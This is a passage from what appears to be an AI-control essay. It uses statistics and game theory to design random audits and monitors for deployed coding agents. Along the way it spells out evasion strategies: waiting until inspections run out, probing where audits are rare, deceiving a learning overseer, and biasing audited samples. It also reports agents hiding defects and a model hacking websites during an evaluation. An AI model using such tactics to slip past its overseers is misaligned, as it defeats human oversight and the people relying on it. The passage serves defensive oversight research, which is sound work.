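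With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping records for 30 days, partly for this reason. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, attackers have used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. These attacks involved people misusing a model, but the same records would help catch a model that spread its own misconduct over many sessions.

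A monitor can pool evidence in two ways. In the Axios example, it has to fit together pieces that mean little separately, and it might discover a plan the same way. To detect a habit, it can add up weak evidence of the same kind, using well-understood statistical methods.

### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a monitor gives each of the coding agent's tasks a suspicion score. While the agent behaves as it did in testing, the scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Then the agent learns a habit that raises the average by 0.3. Assume for now that the scores follow a bell curve and are independent of each other.

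One task reveals almost nothing about the change. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary tasks, the company has to set the alarm at a score of 3.09, and only about 0.26% of tasks would score that high after the change.

An average over many tasks is much steadier. The average of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the alarm level must be 3.09 of these smaller standard deviations above 0. For a 90% chance of detecting the change, the new average must be another 1.28 of them above the alarm level. Together these conditions give

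$$0.3 = \frac{3.09 + 1.28}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{4.37}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 212.$$

So the company needs about 212 tasks, or roughly a week's work for this agent, and should investigate if their average score is above 0.21.

That calculation is for a fixed batch of tasks, all of them done after the change. In practice, the company doesn't know when the agent will change. If it happens halfway through a batch, the earlier scores dilute the evidence. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection, deals with this by updating a running total after every task. If $x_t$ is the score of task $t$, the total is

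$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.15),$$

starting from $S_0 = 0$. The 0.15 is half of the shift that the company wants to detect. Scores of 0.5, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.1, for example, give totals of 0.35, 0, 1.05 and 1.00. Before the change, the total tends to fall by 0.15 per task, but it can't go below zero, so a long record of good behaviour doesn't build up credit that the agent could later use. After the change, it tends to rise by 0.15 per task until it crosses the alarm level.

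The alarm level determines how the company trades speed against false alarms. By a standard approximation, a level of 20 produces one false alarm in about 12,600 tasks, or roughly one a year, and detects the shift after about 120 tasks on average. Raising the level to 29.4 makes false alarms as rare as in the batch test, about one in 212,000 tasks, and the average delay rises to about 180 tasks. (The delay is an average, so it isn't directly comparable with the batch size of 212, which guarantees a 90% chance of detection.)

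### When pooling fails

Pooling requires many episodes. With 50 tasks instead of 212, the batch test would detect the shift only about 17% of the time. Halving the size of the shift quadruples the number of tasks required. If the habit affects only one task in ten, the average score rises by 0.03 and the test needs about 21,000 tasks. This agent would take 21 months to complete that many, and harm that needs only five tasks would be done long before then.

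The monitor also has to read the episodes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in traffic that the company sampled at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the agent would have to complete about 106,000 tasks before the monitor had read 212 of them.

Shared memory makes the episodes less informative, because scores from sessions that load the same notes tend to rise and fall together. If tasks come in groups of ten and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the batch test needs about 590 tasks instead of 212.

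Averages are also bad at detecting rare, serious events. Thezvi notes that one Anthropic evaluation gave Claude unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that it hacked real websites in three of them. Even if each of the three had scored 10 standard deviations above normal, they would have raised the average by only about 0.0002 standard deviations. An alarm on single episodes is the right tool for such cases. Stored records still helped, since Anthropic discovered the problem in a large retrospective review.

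The baseline can also move. If the agent's work becomes more sensitive, as the Enron emails did, its scores may rise although its behaviour hasn't changed. A company could avoid these false alarms by recalculating the baseline every month, but then it might miss a gradual change. A habit that added 0.05 a month to scores would raise them by 0.3 in six months, but each monthly comparison would show only the 0.05 shift, which takes about 7,600 tasks to detect. As in the memory experiments, running the originally tested model on a sample of the same tasks gives a better comparison.

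The test also needs a score that responds to the problem. In the notebook case, the automated scores looked normal throughout, so pooling more of them wouldn't have helped. The pace of the whole project exposed the agents. Missing data can also look like good behaviour. For eleven months, a setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-risk classifiers for its feedback contractors also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, across about 133 million exchanges. A running total of those flags would have stayed at zero during that period.

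Finally, the evidence may be divided between organisations that don't share their records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which customers can keep activity logs in their own cloud storage. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer's staff. This allows evidence to be pooled across one customer's sessions and accounts, but if nobody combines evidence from different customers, a habit that affects all of them can remain undetected. If the 212 tasks are divided equally between 20 customers, each has a less than 2% chance of detecting the shift. The chance that at least one detects it is about 29%, compared with 90% for the combined data.

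Customers could fix this without revealing their transcripts. The batch test needs only the number of tasks and the sum of their scores from each customer, as long as they all use the same monitor and baseline. Those totals could show that the agent had changed, but someone would still have to read the transcripts to learn how. The totals also wouldn't help find a plan split between two customers, because the monitor would need to see the content of both parts.

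## Oversight as a repeated inspection game

Averages and running totals can show that an agent has changed, but they don't predict what it would do if it were studying its overseers. Game theorists have worked on this kind of problem since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, while the other side looks for a way to cheat.

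### The game and its solution

In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), von Stengel generalised Dresher's game. It works like this:

1. The game lasts *n* periods, and the inspector has *m* inspections to spread over them.
2. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect. At the same time, the other player, called the inspectee, decides whether to break the rules.
3. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and the game then ends.
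4. Otherwise play continues. The inspectee sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left. The inspector doesn't find out about violations in periods without an inspection.

For AI control, a period is a task, an inspection is an audit, and the inspectee is the untrusted model.

In the simplest case, the inspectee intends only one violation. If it succeeds, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the inspectee loses *b* and the inspector gains *b*, where *b* is the penalty factor, the size of the penalty relative to the gain. If the inspectee complies throughout, both get 0. Let $v(n,m)$ be the value of the game, meaning the inspector's average result when both sides play as well as they can. The inspector's results in the first period are then:

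| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | $v(n-1,m-1)$ | $b$ |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | $v(n-1,m)$ | $-1$ |

The table defines the value of a long game recursively, from the values of shorter ones. If no inspections are left, the inspectee can violate freely, so $v(n,0)=-1$. If there is an inspection for every period, the inspectee complies, so $v(n,n)=0$.

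In a game with two periods, one inspection and $b=1$, suppose the inspector inspects in the first period with probability $p$. The average result is $-p$ if the inspectee complies and $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ if it violates. The inspectee would exploit any difference between these results, so the inspector should make them equal, which gives $p=1/3$ and a value of $-1/3$.

Solving longer games in the same way, from the end backwards, leads to a formula. For one intended violation and $b=1$,

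$$v(n,m) = -\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}}, \qquad p=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n-1}{i}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}},$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. Dresher had already found the value, and von Stengel added the inspection probability. With ten periods and two inspections, the value is $-36/56$, or −0.64, and the inspector inspects in the first period with probability $10/56$, or 0.18. With five inspections, the value is −0.20 and the probability is 0.40.

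The value of −0.64 is the 18% chance of catching an inspectee that violates in the first period minus the 82% chance that it escapes. With five inspections, the chance of catching it rises to 40%.

The inspectee can get the same average without risk by complying until the inspections run out. With two inspections, they run out before the last period in 64% of games, and the inspectee can then violate safely. In the other 36%, it complies to the end. With five inspections, it gets a safe opportunity in only 20% of games.

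The inspector therefore has to save inspections for the end. An inspector who chose two of the ten periods at random would inspect the last one 20% of the time, and an inspectee who waited until then would succeed in 80% of games instead of 64%. If there is only one inspection, the best schedule gives the last period twice the probability of any other.

If the inspectee intends to violate as often as possible, the value with two inspections is −2.14, meaning that the inspectee gains 2.14 on average from successful violations, net of any penalty. With no inspections it would gain 10, so two inspections prevent almost four-fifths of the loss. Against an inspectee that wants only one violation, they reduce the loss by about a third, from 1 to 0.64. Inspections help more against repeated violations because catching one also prevents all the later ones.

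The best inspection schedule is the same in both cases. Von Stengel proved that it doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how many it has already got away with, so a company can use it even if it can't tell an unnoticed attack from a clean task. The schedule also works when some violations are worth more than others, provided the penalty for each is the same multiple of the gain from it. For example, a thief might have to steal nuclear material several times to build one bomb. If only the third successful violation is worth anything, the inspectee's average gain falls to 0.375.

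The effect of an inspection also depends on whether the game ends at the first catch. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, studies a version in which it continues. Each day, a polluter can dump a truckload of toxic waste in a river or pay to dispose of it legally. With 20 loads, 20 days, one inspection and legal disposal at half the price of a fine, the polluter does best by dumping almost every load and paying about one fine. In von Stengel's game, which ends at the first catch, a single inspection over the same number of periods cuts the violator's average gain from 20 to about 9. A company that corrects its agent after a catch but keeps using it is closer to the polluter's game.

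### Committing to a random schedule

In the games so far, the inspector gains whatever the inspectee loses. That is unrealistic for a company, which would still suffer if it caught its agent sabotaging something, because it would have to investigate and perhaps withdraw a useful product. The company would prefer that the agent not attempt sabotage at all.

If the inspector can't commit to inspecting, the inspectee won't always comply. If it did, the inspector would stop inspecting to save effort, and the inspectee would then do better to violate. Both sides therefore end up acting at random, and some violations occur. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) mentions an argument by Tsebelis that heavier penalties don't reduce crime in such a game, because the authorities respond by enforcing the law less often.

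In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce a random schedule in advance. The inspectee can't likewise announce that it will break the rules, because it has promised to comply. Von Stengel applied this idea to the longer game and found that the inspector should commit to the same probabilities as before. The inspectee then gains equally from complying and violating while inspections remain. It complies because the inspector could otherwise commit to a very slightly higher rate, which would make violating the worse choice.

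Suppose there are ten periods, two inspections, one intended violation and $b=1$, and that the inspector's loss from a caught violation is half the loss from an uncaught one. Commitment reduces the inspector's average loss from 0.89 to 0.64. All of the remaining loss comes from violations after the inspections have run out.

The benefit can be much larger. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, give the example of a police chief who chooses each day between high and low inspection of drivers. The chief's payoffs are:

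| | Drivers speed | Drivers don't speed |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Low inspection | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Low inspection is better for the chief whatever the drivers do. The drivers know this, so they speed, and the chief's payoff is 0.20. If the chief instead commits to high inspection on a random 20% of days, the drivers gain nothing by speeding, so they slow down and the chief's average payoff rises to 0.94.

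The rule is hard to keep because, on any given day, the chief would still do better to inspect less. A company that had found nothing in a year of audits would also have a good argument for cutting them, and a patient agent could wait for the cuts. Von Stengel suggests using something like a roulette wheel, whose probabilities others can verify. A company could get a similar result by letting an outside party check its random draws and confirm that the audits took place.

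*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) shows that an authority can sometimes do better by responding to each offence in proportion to its severity than by committing to a policy in advance, especially if penalties are low and catching the offender undoes some of the harm. The second condition partly holds for AI agents, since auditors can remove harmful code. But a flexible authority must see how serious an offence is before deciding how hard to investigate, and a company can't do that with sabotage it hasn't noticed.

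The schedule also needs to have no pattern that an agent could learn to exploit. Suppose the company with the coding agent picked exactly 20 of each month's 1,000 tasks at random. An agent that could see and count the audits would know after the 20th that the rest of the month's tasks, about 47 on average, would not be audited. If the company instead audits each task independently with a 2% probability, the count doesn't help the agent predict the next audit. The disadvantage is an uneven workload, with 30 or more audits in about one month in 50.

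This protection applies only to the random draws. If people use a monitor's scores to choose which other tasks to audit, the agent may still learn what gets a high score.

### Regret, and opponents that adapt

An overseer who doesn't know what the agent wants can't calculate the best commitment. One alternative is to learn from experience which checks work. The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned. If $x_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the player took, the regret per round over $n$ rounds is

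$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(x_t(a)-x_t(a_t)\bigr).$$

A learning method has no regret, in the technical sense, if this average falls to zero as the rounds continue, whatever the opponent does.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that always choosing whatever has worked best so far can fail completely. Suppose an overseer can audit one of two kinds of task each week and always chooses the kind with more known attacks. An agent that understands this attacks the other kind every time, and the overseer never catches it. Auditing the same kind every week, whichever it was, would have caught about half the attacks. Any method without randomness has the same weakness, because the opponent can calculate the next choice.

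Randomized methods do better. One called exponential weights makes successful actions more likely without ruling the others out. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.05. This guarantee assumes the player learns after each round what every action would have earned. Auditors rarely know this, because they don't find out how much harm was done in the tasks they didn't check.

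Regret compares the player's actions with the alternatives, assuming that the opponent would have made the same moves anyway. That is true of an oblivious adversary, which ignores what the player does, such as a red team that writes all its attack transcripts in advance. The assumption fails when the opponent learns too, because an adaptive adversary would have responded to different checks with different moves.

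In the police chief example, low inspection would have given a higher payoff than high inspection on every day in the record, whether or not people were speeding. A chief who minimises regret therefore learns to inspect as little as possible, and ends up with a payoff of 0.20 instead of 0.94. The chief has almost no regret, but this is misleading because the calculation leaves out how drivers respond to inspection.

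*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret, which compares the player's result with what would have happened if the player had used a different strategy from the start and the adversary had responded to it. No method can keep policy regret low against every adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary's memory is limited, the player can adapt an ordinary method by grouping rounds into batches longer than that memory, as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes. In oversight, this would mean keeping each audit policy in place for longer than the agent can remember before judging how well it worked.

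Blocki and colleagues study a more general situation, which they call a bounded-memory game. The payoffs in each round can depend on the last *m* outcomes. For example, a hospital might lose more from a privacy violation if it had recently suffered others. They also define a *k*-adaptive adversary, which responds to what it has seen but forgets everything and starts again after at most *k* rounds. Their examples are tourists and temporary staff, who leave after a while and are replaced by newcomers.

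A defender can take advantage of the forgetting. Suppose each tourist stays for seven days and doesn't speed after the first day if inspection was high that day. The chief then needs high inspection only once a week, when the new tourist arrives. The average payoff is 0.96 if the tourist drives slowly on the first day and 0.88 if not.

The table shows which AI systems these adversaries resemble and whether a defender can learn to do about as well as the best fixed strategy.

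| Adversary | What its next move can depend on | Similar AI system | What the defender can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The round number, but no earlier outcomes | A frozen model with no memory between tasks | Approximately low regret, efficiently |
| *k*-adaptive | Everything since its last reset | A model whose memory the company regularly clears | Low regret, but not efficiently |
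| Fully adaptive | The whole history | A model whose memory the company never clears | No general method |

Blocki and colleagues prove that when the defender can't see the adversary's moves, no efficient method can guarantee low regret compared with every fixed strategy, even if the adversary is oblivious. This holds unless NP equals RP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a game in which the defender's payoff depends on how much of the puzzle it has solved, so a fast way to play well would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

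Approximate methods get around the result for oblivious adversaries, but Blocki and colleagues leave open whether an efficient one exists for *k*-adaptive adversaries. Their own method is slow, and its guarantee is of little use to a company handling 1,000 tasks a month. With payoffs that depend on seven past outcomes and only two strategies to choose between, guaranteed regret falls below 0.1 only after more than 100 million rounds, which would take over 8,000 years at that rate. The method might do much better in practice.

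A *k*-adaptive adversary must forget everything at once. An adversary that always remembers the last *k* rounds is less limited, because it can use its own actions as reminders and so pass information forward indefinitely. A coding agent could do this by leaving comments in the company's code, even if the company deleted every note older than a month.

### How a learning overseer can lose

A clever opponent can still exploit an overseer that has low regret. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show that, under mild conditions, a player who knows that the other is using a no-regret method can get at least about its commitment value. This is the most the player could get by announcing a strategy and letting the other side respond as well as possible.

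Learning can therefore give the advantage of commitment to the inspected party instead of the inspector. If a police chief learns from experience, drivers can keep speeding until the chief settles on a low rate of inspection. They don't need to announce this strategy, because their behaviour teaches the chief what to expect.

The opponent can sometimes get even more. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner has three actions and tends to choose the one with the highest total payoff so far. In the version below, the learner is an overseer with three policies, A, B and C, and the opponent is an agent with two moves, X and Y. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the overseer's.

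| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Y | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agent plays X for the first 500. The overseer settles on A, which has a slightly positive total, while B's total falls to −500. Then the agent switches to Y. A's total soon drops below zero, so the overseer changes to C. The right response would be B, which now earns 1 in every round, but B's total takes the whole second half to climb back to 0. The agent gains 2 in almost every round after the switch and averages about 1 over the whole game, although its commitment value is 0.

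A company that judged its agent by its lifetime record could be fooled by the same trick. After 50,000 clean tasks, 50 detected problems would raise the agent's lifetime problem rate to only 0.1%. The cumulative-sum test avoids this mistake.

Overseers who want to keep learning can use a method with a stricter guarantee, no swap regret. This means the overseer couldn't have done much better by replacing one policy with another every time it used the first. The overseer in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it chose C. In those rounds B would have been better from the start, so B's earlier losses don't delay the switch to B. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't do better than its commitment value against such a learner. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game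 in which an opponent can exploit it. The game in the proof may be artificial, though, because it gives the opponent a huge number of moves.

The same limit holds when the learner has only two actions, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss. An overseer that only decides whether to audit has two actions, so this particular trick doesn't work against it, but the drivers' simpler trick still does.

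An overseer might instead try to learn what the agent wants and then calculate the best commitment, but the agent can interfere with this too. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes how a player can consistently imitate someone with different aims, so that the other side prepares for the wrong opponent. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in various settings the deceiver can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal. According to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), a deceiver that knows the other side's payoffs can steer a no-regret learner towards an outcome the deceiver prefers.

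*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) reports earlier work on security games, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets. That work found that, under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is to pretend that the game is zero-sum. The defender then gets only what it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about the attacker. A company that suspected its agent of this deception might as well plan for the worst case from the start.

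These results assume an opponent that understands how its overseer learns and can plan over hundreds of rounds. They show what is possible in principle, but nobody has shown that a deployed model does it. A fixed random rule still seems safer than a predictable rule that responds to the agent's recent behaviour.

### How well the game fits a deployed model

The game fits AI control best when a catch ends the deployment, because this makes trial and error risky for the agent. If the safeguards catch 90% of attempts, an agent's first two attempts both go undetected only 1% of the time. At lower detection rates, the agent can experiment much more. The last row of the table is for random 2% audits in which people, without help from a monitor, recognise 95% of the attacks they see.

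| Chance of catching each attempt | First two both escape | First ten all escape | Average escapes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 9 |
| 1.9% | 96% | 83% | 52 |

These figures are for an agent that doesn't improve. If it learned from each escape, its later attempts would be harder to catch. When the company catches the agent, it also has to stop every copy that shares the agent's memory, since those copies could otherwise learn from the one caught. And if the safeguards only block an action and let the agent carry on, the agent loses very little from a failed attempt.

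An agent can learn where audits are less frequent while doing only harmless work. Suppose auditors check 5% of database changes and 1% of documentation changes, and the agent can see which ones they check. After 200 honest tasks of each kind, it would have seen about ten audits of database changes and two of documentation changes. It could also do something unusual but permitted and see whether anybody objected. The threat of shutdown doesn't discourage any of this, because none of it breaks a rule. If auditors checked both kinds of change at random and at the same rate, there would be no difference to discover, and hiding the audits would make any difference harder to detect.

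It is much less clear what the payoffs mean for a model. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a formula for how often an inspector must inspect to deter violations. If a violation gains $l$, the fine is $f$ and an inspection detects a violation with probability $\lambda$, the required inspection rate is

$$q^* = \frac{l}{\lambda(l+f)}.$$

When the fine equals the gain from a violation and inspections detect 95% of violations, the inspector has to check about 53% of the work to deter violations. If the inspector checks only 2%, the fine must be about 52 times the gain. A company can fine a contractor or dismiss an employee, but a model has no salary to lose, and nobody knows how to measure what it would gain from sabotage.

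Shutdown is the closest thing to a penalty, but it matters only if the model has a goal that requires it to keep running. Setting the penalty factor to zero in von Stengel's game represents a model whose goals aren't affected by being caught. With ten periods, two inspections and one intended violation, such a model avoids being caught 80% of the time. Shutdown still limits a model whose goal is to cause harm repeatedly, but it doesn't deter one whose goal takes only a single act.

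Guessing the penalty wrongly can make inspections less effective. If the inspector believes that being caught is ten times as bad for the model as a violation is good, the best first-period inspection rate falls from 20% to about 8%, because the inspector expects the penalty to deter the model. If the model doesn't care about the penalty, it can violate in the first period and escape about 92% of the time. Companies should therefore choose their audit rates without relying on deterrence, unless they have evidence of what the model is trying to avoid.

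A model that knows the company will replace it next week has little left to lose from a shutdown, so the company should continue its audits until the last day. Withdrawing a valuable agent is also expensive, and if the company hesitates to do so after catching it misbehaving, it weakens the threat that is meant to deter the model. The company would therefore need to commit to withdrawing a model it catches, as well as to auditing it.

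Finally, some harmful behaviour isn't strategic. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, the agents that hid software defects were following habits from earlier repairs, so no threatened penalty would have deterred them. Random audits could still find the hidden defects if the auditors recognised them.

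## How many audits are needed when the model can see the results

The number of random audits a company needs depends on whether they are meant to catch a particular harmful act, estimate how often something happens in the agent's work, or deter the agent from trying to cause harm. Some of these jobs are much harder when the agent can see past audit results, while others are almost unchanged.

### Catching a harmful act

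Randomly auditing 20 of the coding agent's 1,000 monthly tasks gives each harmful task a 2% chance of being audited, whatever the agent has learned from past audits.

The company has a low chance of opening one particular task unless it audits most of the work. Out of 1,000 tasks, it needs 500 audits for a 50% chance and 950 for a 95% chance. Harm spread over many tasks is easier to find. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks are harmful, 58 audits give about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them.

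The number of audits has to grow with the amount of work. If the agent starts doing 10,000 tasks a month and auditors still check 20, the chance that they check a particular task falls to 0.2%.

Learning can still make the harm harder to recognise. If auditors recognised only half of the agent's attacks instead of 95%, the company would need almost twice as many audits for the same chance of catching one.

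### Estimating a rate

A company might also use audits to estimate quantities such as the share of the agent's changes that lack proper tests. Standard sampling theory assumes that the whole population exists before anyone samples it, but an agent that sees which tasks auditors choose can adjust its work on later tasks in response.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe this as a game between a sampler and an adversary. Each round has three steps:

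1. The adversary produces an item, which can depend on everything it has seen so far.
2. The sampler decides at random whether to add the item to its sample.
3. The adversary sees the updated sample.

The adversary wins if the final sample gives a misleading picture of all the items.

In the paper's main example, the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the sample is used to estimate their median. The adversary starts with 0.5. It then makes all later numbers larger than the current one if the sampler keeps it, and smaller if the sampler skips it. The adversary does this by always choosing the midpoint of the range that remains.

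Suppose the sampler keeps 0.5, skips 0.75, skips 0.625 and keeps 0.5625. Both numbers it kept are smaller than both it skipped, and this remains true however long the game lasts. If the sampler keeps 20 numbers out of 1,000, they will be the 20 smallest, so the sample's median will be close to the 10th smallest number instead of the 500th.

A coding agent could in principle do the same with the riskiness of its work. It would make each task slightly riskier than any audited so far but less risky than any skipped, so the auditors would see only the safest tasks.

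The attack requires extremely fine distinctions between levels of risk, because the remaining range halves with each task. On a scale with a million levels, the agent would have none left to choose between after about 20 tasks. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev therefore regard this version of the attack as theoretical, and ask how large a sample must be when the number of possible distinctions is limited.

### One question or a million

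Seeing the sample gives the adversary very little advantage on a single question chosen in advance. Suppose the company wants to know what share of tasks change the payment code. The agent can decide whether its next task changes that code, but it can't affect whether auditors choose that task. The sampling error behaves like the fair game described earlier, in which no betting system gives the gambler an expected profit.

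Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove a bound for reservoir sampling, which maintains a sample of fixed size $k$. The first $k$ items all go into the sample. After that, item number $i$ enters with probability $k/i$ and replaces a randomly chosen member. To estimate one share to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

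For an estimate within 10 percentage points with a 5% chance of error, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The formula gives $200 \times \ln 40$, or 738 items.

Auditors often want to ask more than one question. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each task, such as whether it changed a password check, give about a million possible combinations. An auditor who looks through the sample for suspicious patterns is in effect asking about all of them. The agent can watch the sample and exaggerate whichever error appears, so it doesn't need to know in advance which question the sample will lead the auditor to answer wrongly.

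To cover every question, the proof divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them and applies the union bound. If $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of questions, the condition becomes

$$k \ge \frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{R}| + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a million questions, this gives $200 \times (13.82 + 3.69)$, or 3,501 items, which is less than five times the sample needed for one question.

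If the adversary can't see the sample, the required size depends on something other than the number of questions. Dogariu and Yu (2023), in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, give the standard result, in which the sample size is proportional to

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of items for which the questions can produce every combination of "yes" and "no" answers. For example, take all questions of the form "is the risk at most $b$?" One item can get either answer, depending on $b$. With two items of different risk, no value of $b$ gives "yes" for the riskier one and "no" for the safer one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even if $b$ can take infinitely many values.

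An adversary that sees the sample can exploit all those values, as the median example shows. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that some families of questions with a VC dimension of 1 need a sample that grows with $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$, apart from a factor that depends on the number of items. Letting the adversary watch can therefore make a larger sample necessary.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) later replaced $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ with a more exact measure, the Littlestone dimension. This is the number of wrong guesses an opponent can force the best possible guesser to make in a yes-or-no guessing game. For cut-offs on a scale with a million levels it is about 20, because each wrong guess can halve the remaining range. On a continuous scale it is infinite, so no fixed sample size is enough against the median attack.

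### What the bounds mean for a company

At 20 audits a month, the company would take about three years to collect 738 audits and more than 14 years to collect 3,501. Even then, an error of 10 percentage points would be far too large for measuring sabotage. Reducing it to one point requires 100 times as many audits, or about 350,000 for the million questions.

These figures allow for the worst case, an adversary with unlimited computing power that follows the most damaging strategy possible, and the proofs don't try to find the smallest number of audits that would work. For audits drawn independently, as the previous section recommended, the corresponding bound for one question is about 4,400 audits on average. That is about six times the figure for a reservoir, but the difference in practice may be smaller. Auditors who check each task as it enters a reservoir will check more than $k$ tasks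 in total, because later tasks replace some of those already checked.

The sample needed for estimation doesn't grow with the number of tasks, unlike the number of audits needed to catch a particular act. For a company whose agents do a million tasks a month, a sample of 3,501 is 0.35% of the work. Estimation is therefore much more practical for a large deployment than for the coding agent in the example.

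Secrecy can reduce the number of audits needed. Alon and colleagues note that if the adversary never learns what is in the sample, the game is equivalent to the ordinary one, where all the items exist beforehand, and the VC dimension again determines the sample size. A company would have to hide more than the list of audited tasks, though, because corrections and deleted code also show the agent what auditors checked.

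An easier approach is to wait until the end of the month to choose which of that month's tasks to check. The agent can't react to a choice that nobody has made yet, so the tasks form a fixed batch even if the agent has seen the results of every earlier month. For one question, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of 185 tasks for an error of 10 percentage points. However, harmful work may go unnoticed for several weeks longer. The estimate also describes only that month, since the agent may change once it sees the results.

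In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) stress that these problems can arise without a malicious opponent. A series of harmless interactions can make new data depend on earlier random choices and gradually invalidate the statistics. They also describe a partial form of secrecy based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about the underlying details. A company could use the same idea to give an agent a rough summary of its audit results instead of a verdict on each task, but the agent would also get less feedback for improving its honest work.

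None of these methods helps if the agent can read the random numbers before the draw. It could then behave well on exactly the tasks that auditors will open.

### Deterring harm

Suppose a harmful act is worth $g$ to the agent and being caught costs it $L$. Auditors choose the task with probability $p$ and recognise the harm with probability $\lambda$. On average, the agent gets

$$g - p\lambda L$$

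from the act, compared with 0 from behaving well. It therefore has a reason to behave only if

$$p\lambda L > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{g}{\lambda L}.$$

If auditors recognise all harm, the audit probability times the penalty must exceed the gain. This condition is slightly stricter than the formula in the previous section, because here the agent keeps the gain even if auditors catch it.

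The condition creates a sharp threshold, so a small cut in the audit rate can change everyone's behaviour at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which half of a population deserves a payment of 1 and the other half deserves 2. Anyone can claim 2, but an auditor who catches a false claim imposes a penalty of 4. A false claim gains 1, so people claim honestly if the audit rate is above 25%. The paying organisation's average result is about 1.87 at a 26% audit rate and 0.24 at 24%.

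A real agent would gain more from some tasks than from others, so its behaviour would probably change more gradually. But the example shows why a company can't assume that cutting audits by a tenth will increase harm by about a tenth.

When the audit budget is limited, a cheater's chance of being audited also depends on how many others cheat. If all 1,000 people in this population claim 2, auditors need more than 250 audits to keep the audit rate above 25%. Das and colleagues prove that with a budget of 250 or fewer audits, universal false claiming is a stable outcome under any audit policy, because no individual gains by becoming honest while everyone else cheats.

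The same thing could happen with copies of a model. Twenty audits may be enough if only 30 tasks look suspicious and auditors concentrate on those. If a shared memory led every copy to do suspicious work at the same time, the 20 audits would again cover only 2% of that work.

### Dividing a limited number of audits

Some harmful acts are worth more to an agent than others, so equal audit rates can waste part of the budget. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses a defender who can audit one of several targets and chooses how severely to punish an attacker. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's idea that combining detection with punishment is the best way to deter crime. The model also includes the harm that punishment can do. In a hospital, for example, heavy fines for looking at patients' records could create a fearful workplace.

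As an invented example of this division, suppose an agent gains 3 by sabotaging task A or 1 by sabotaging task B, but loses 2 instead if auditors check the task it sabotaged. Auditors can check only one task. If they choose each task half the time, sabotaging A gains the agent 0.5 on average. If they choose A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5% of the time, sabotaging either task loses it 0.125 on average, so the agent does better to leave both alone.

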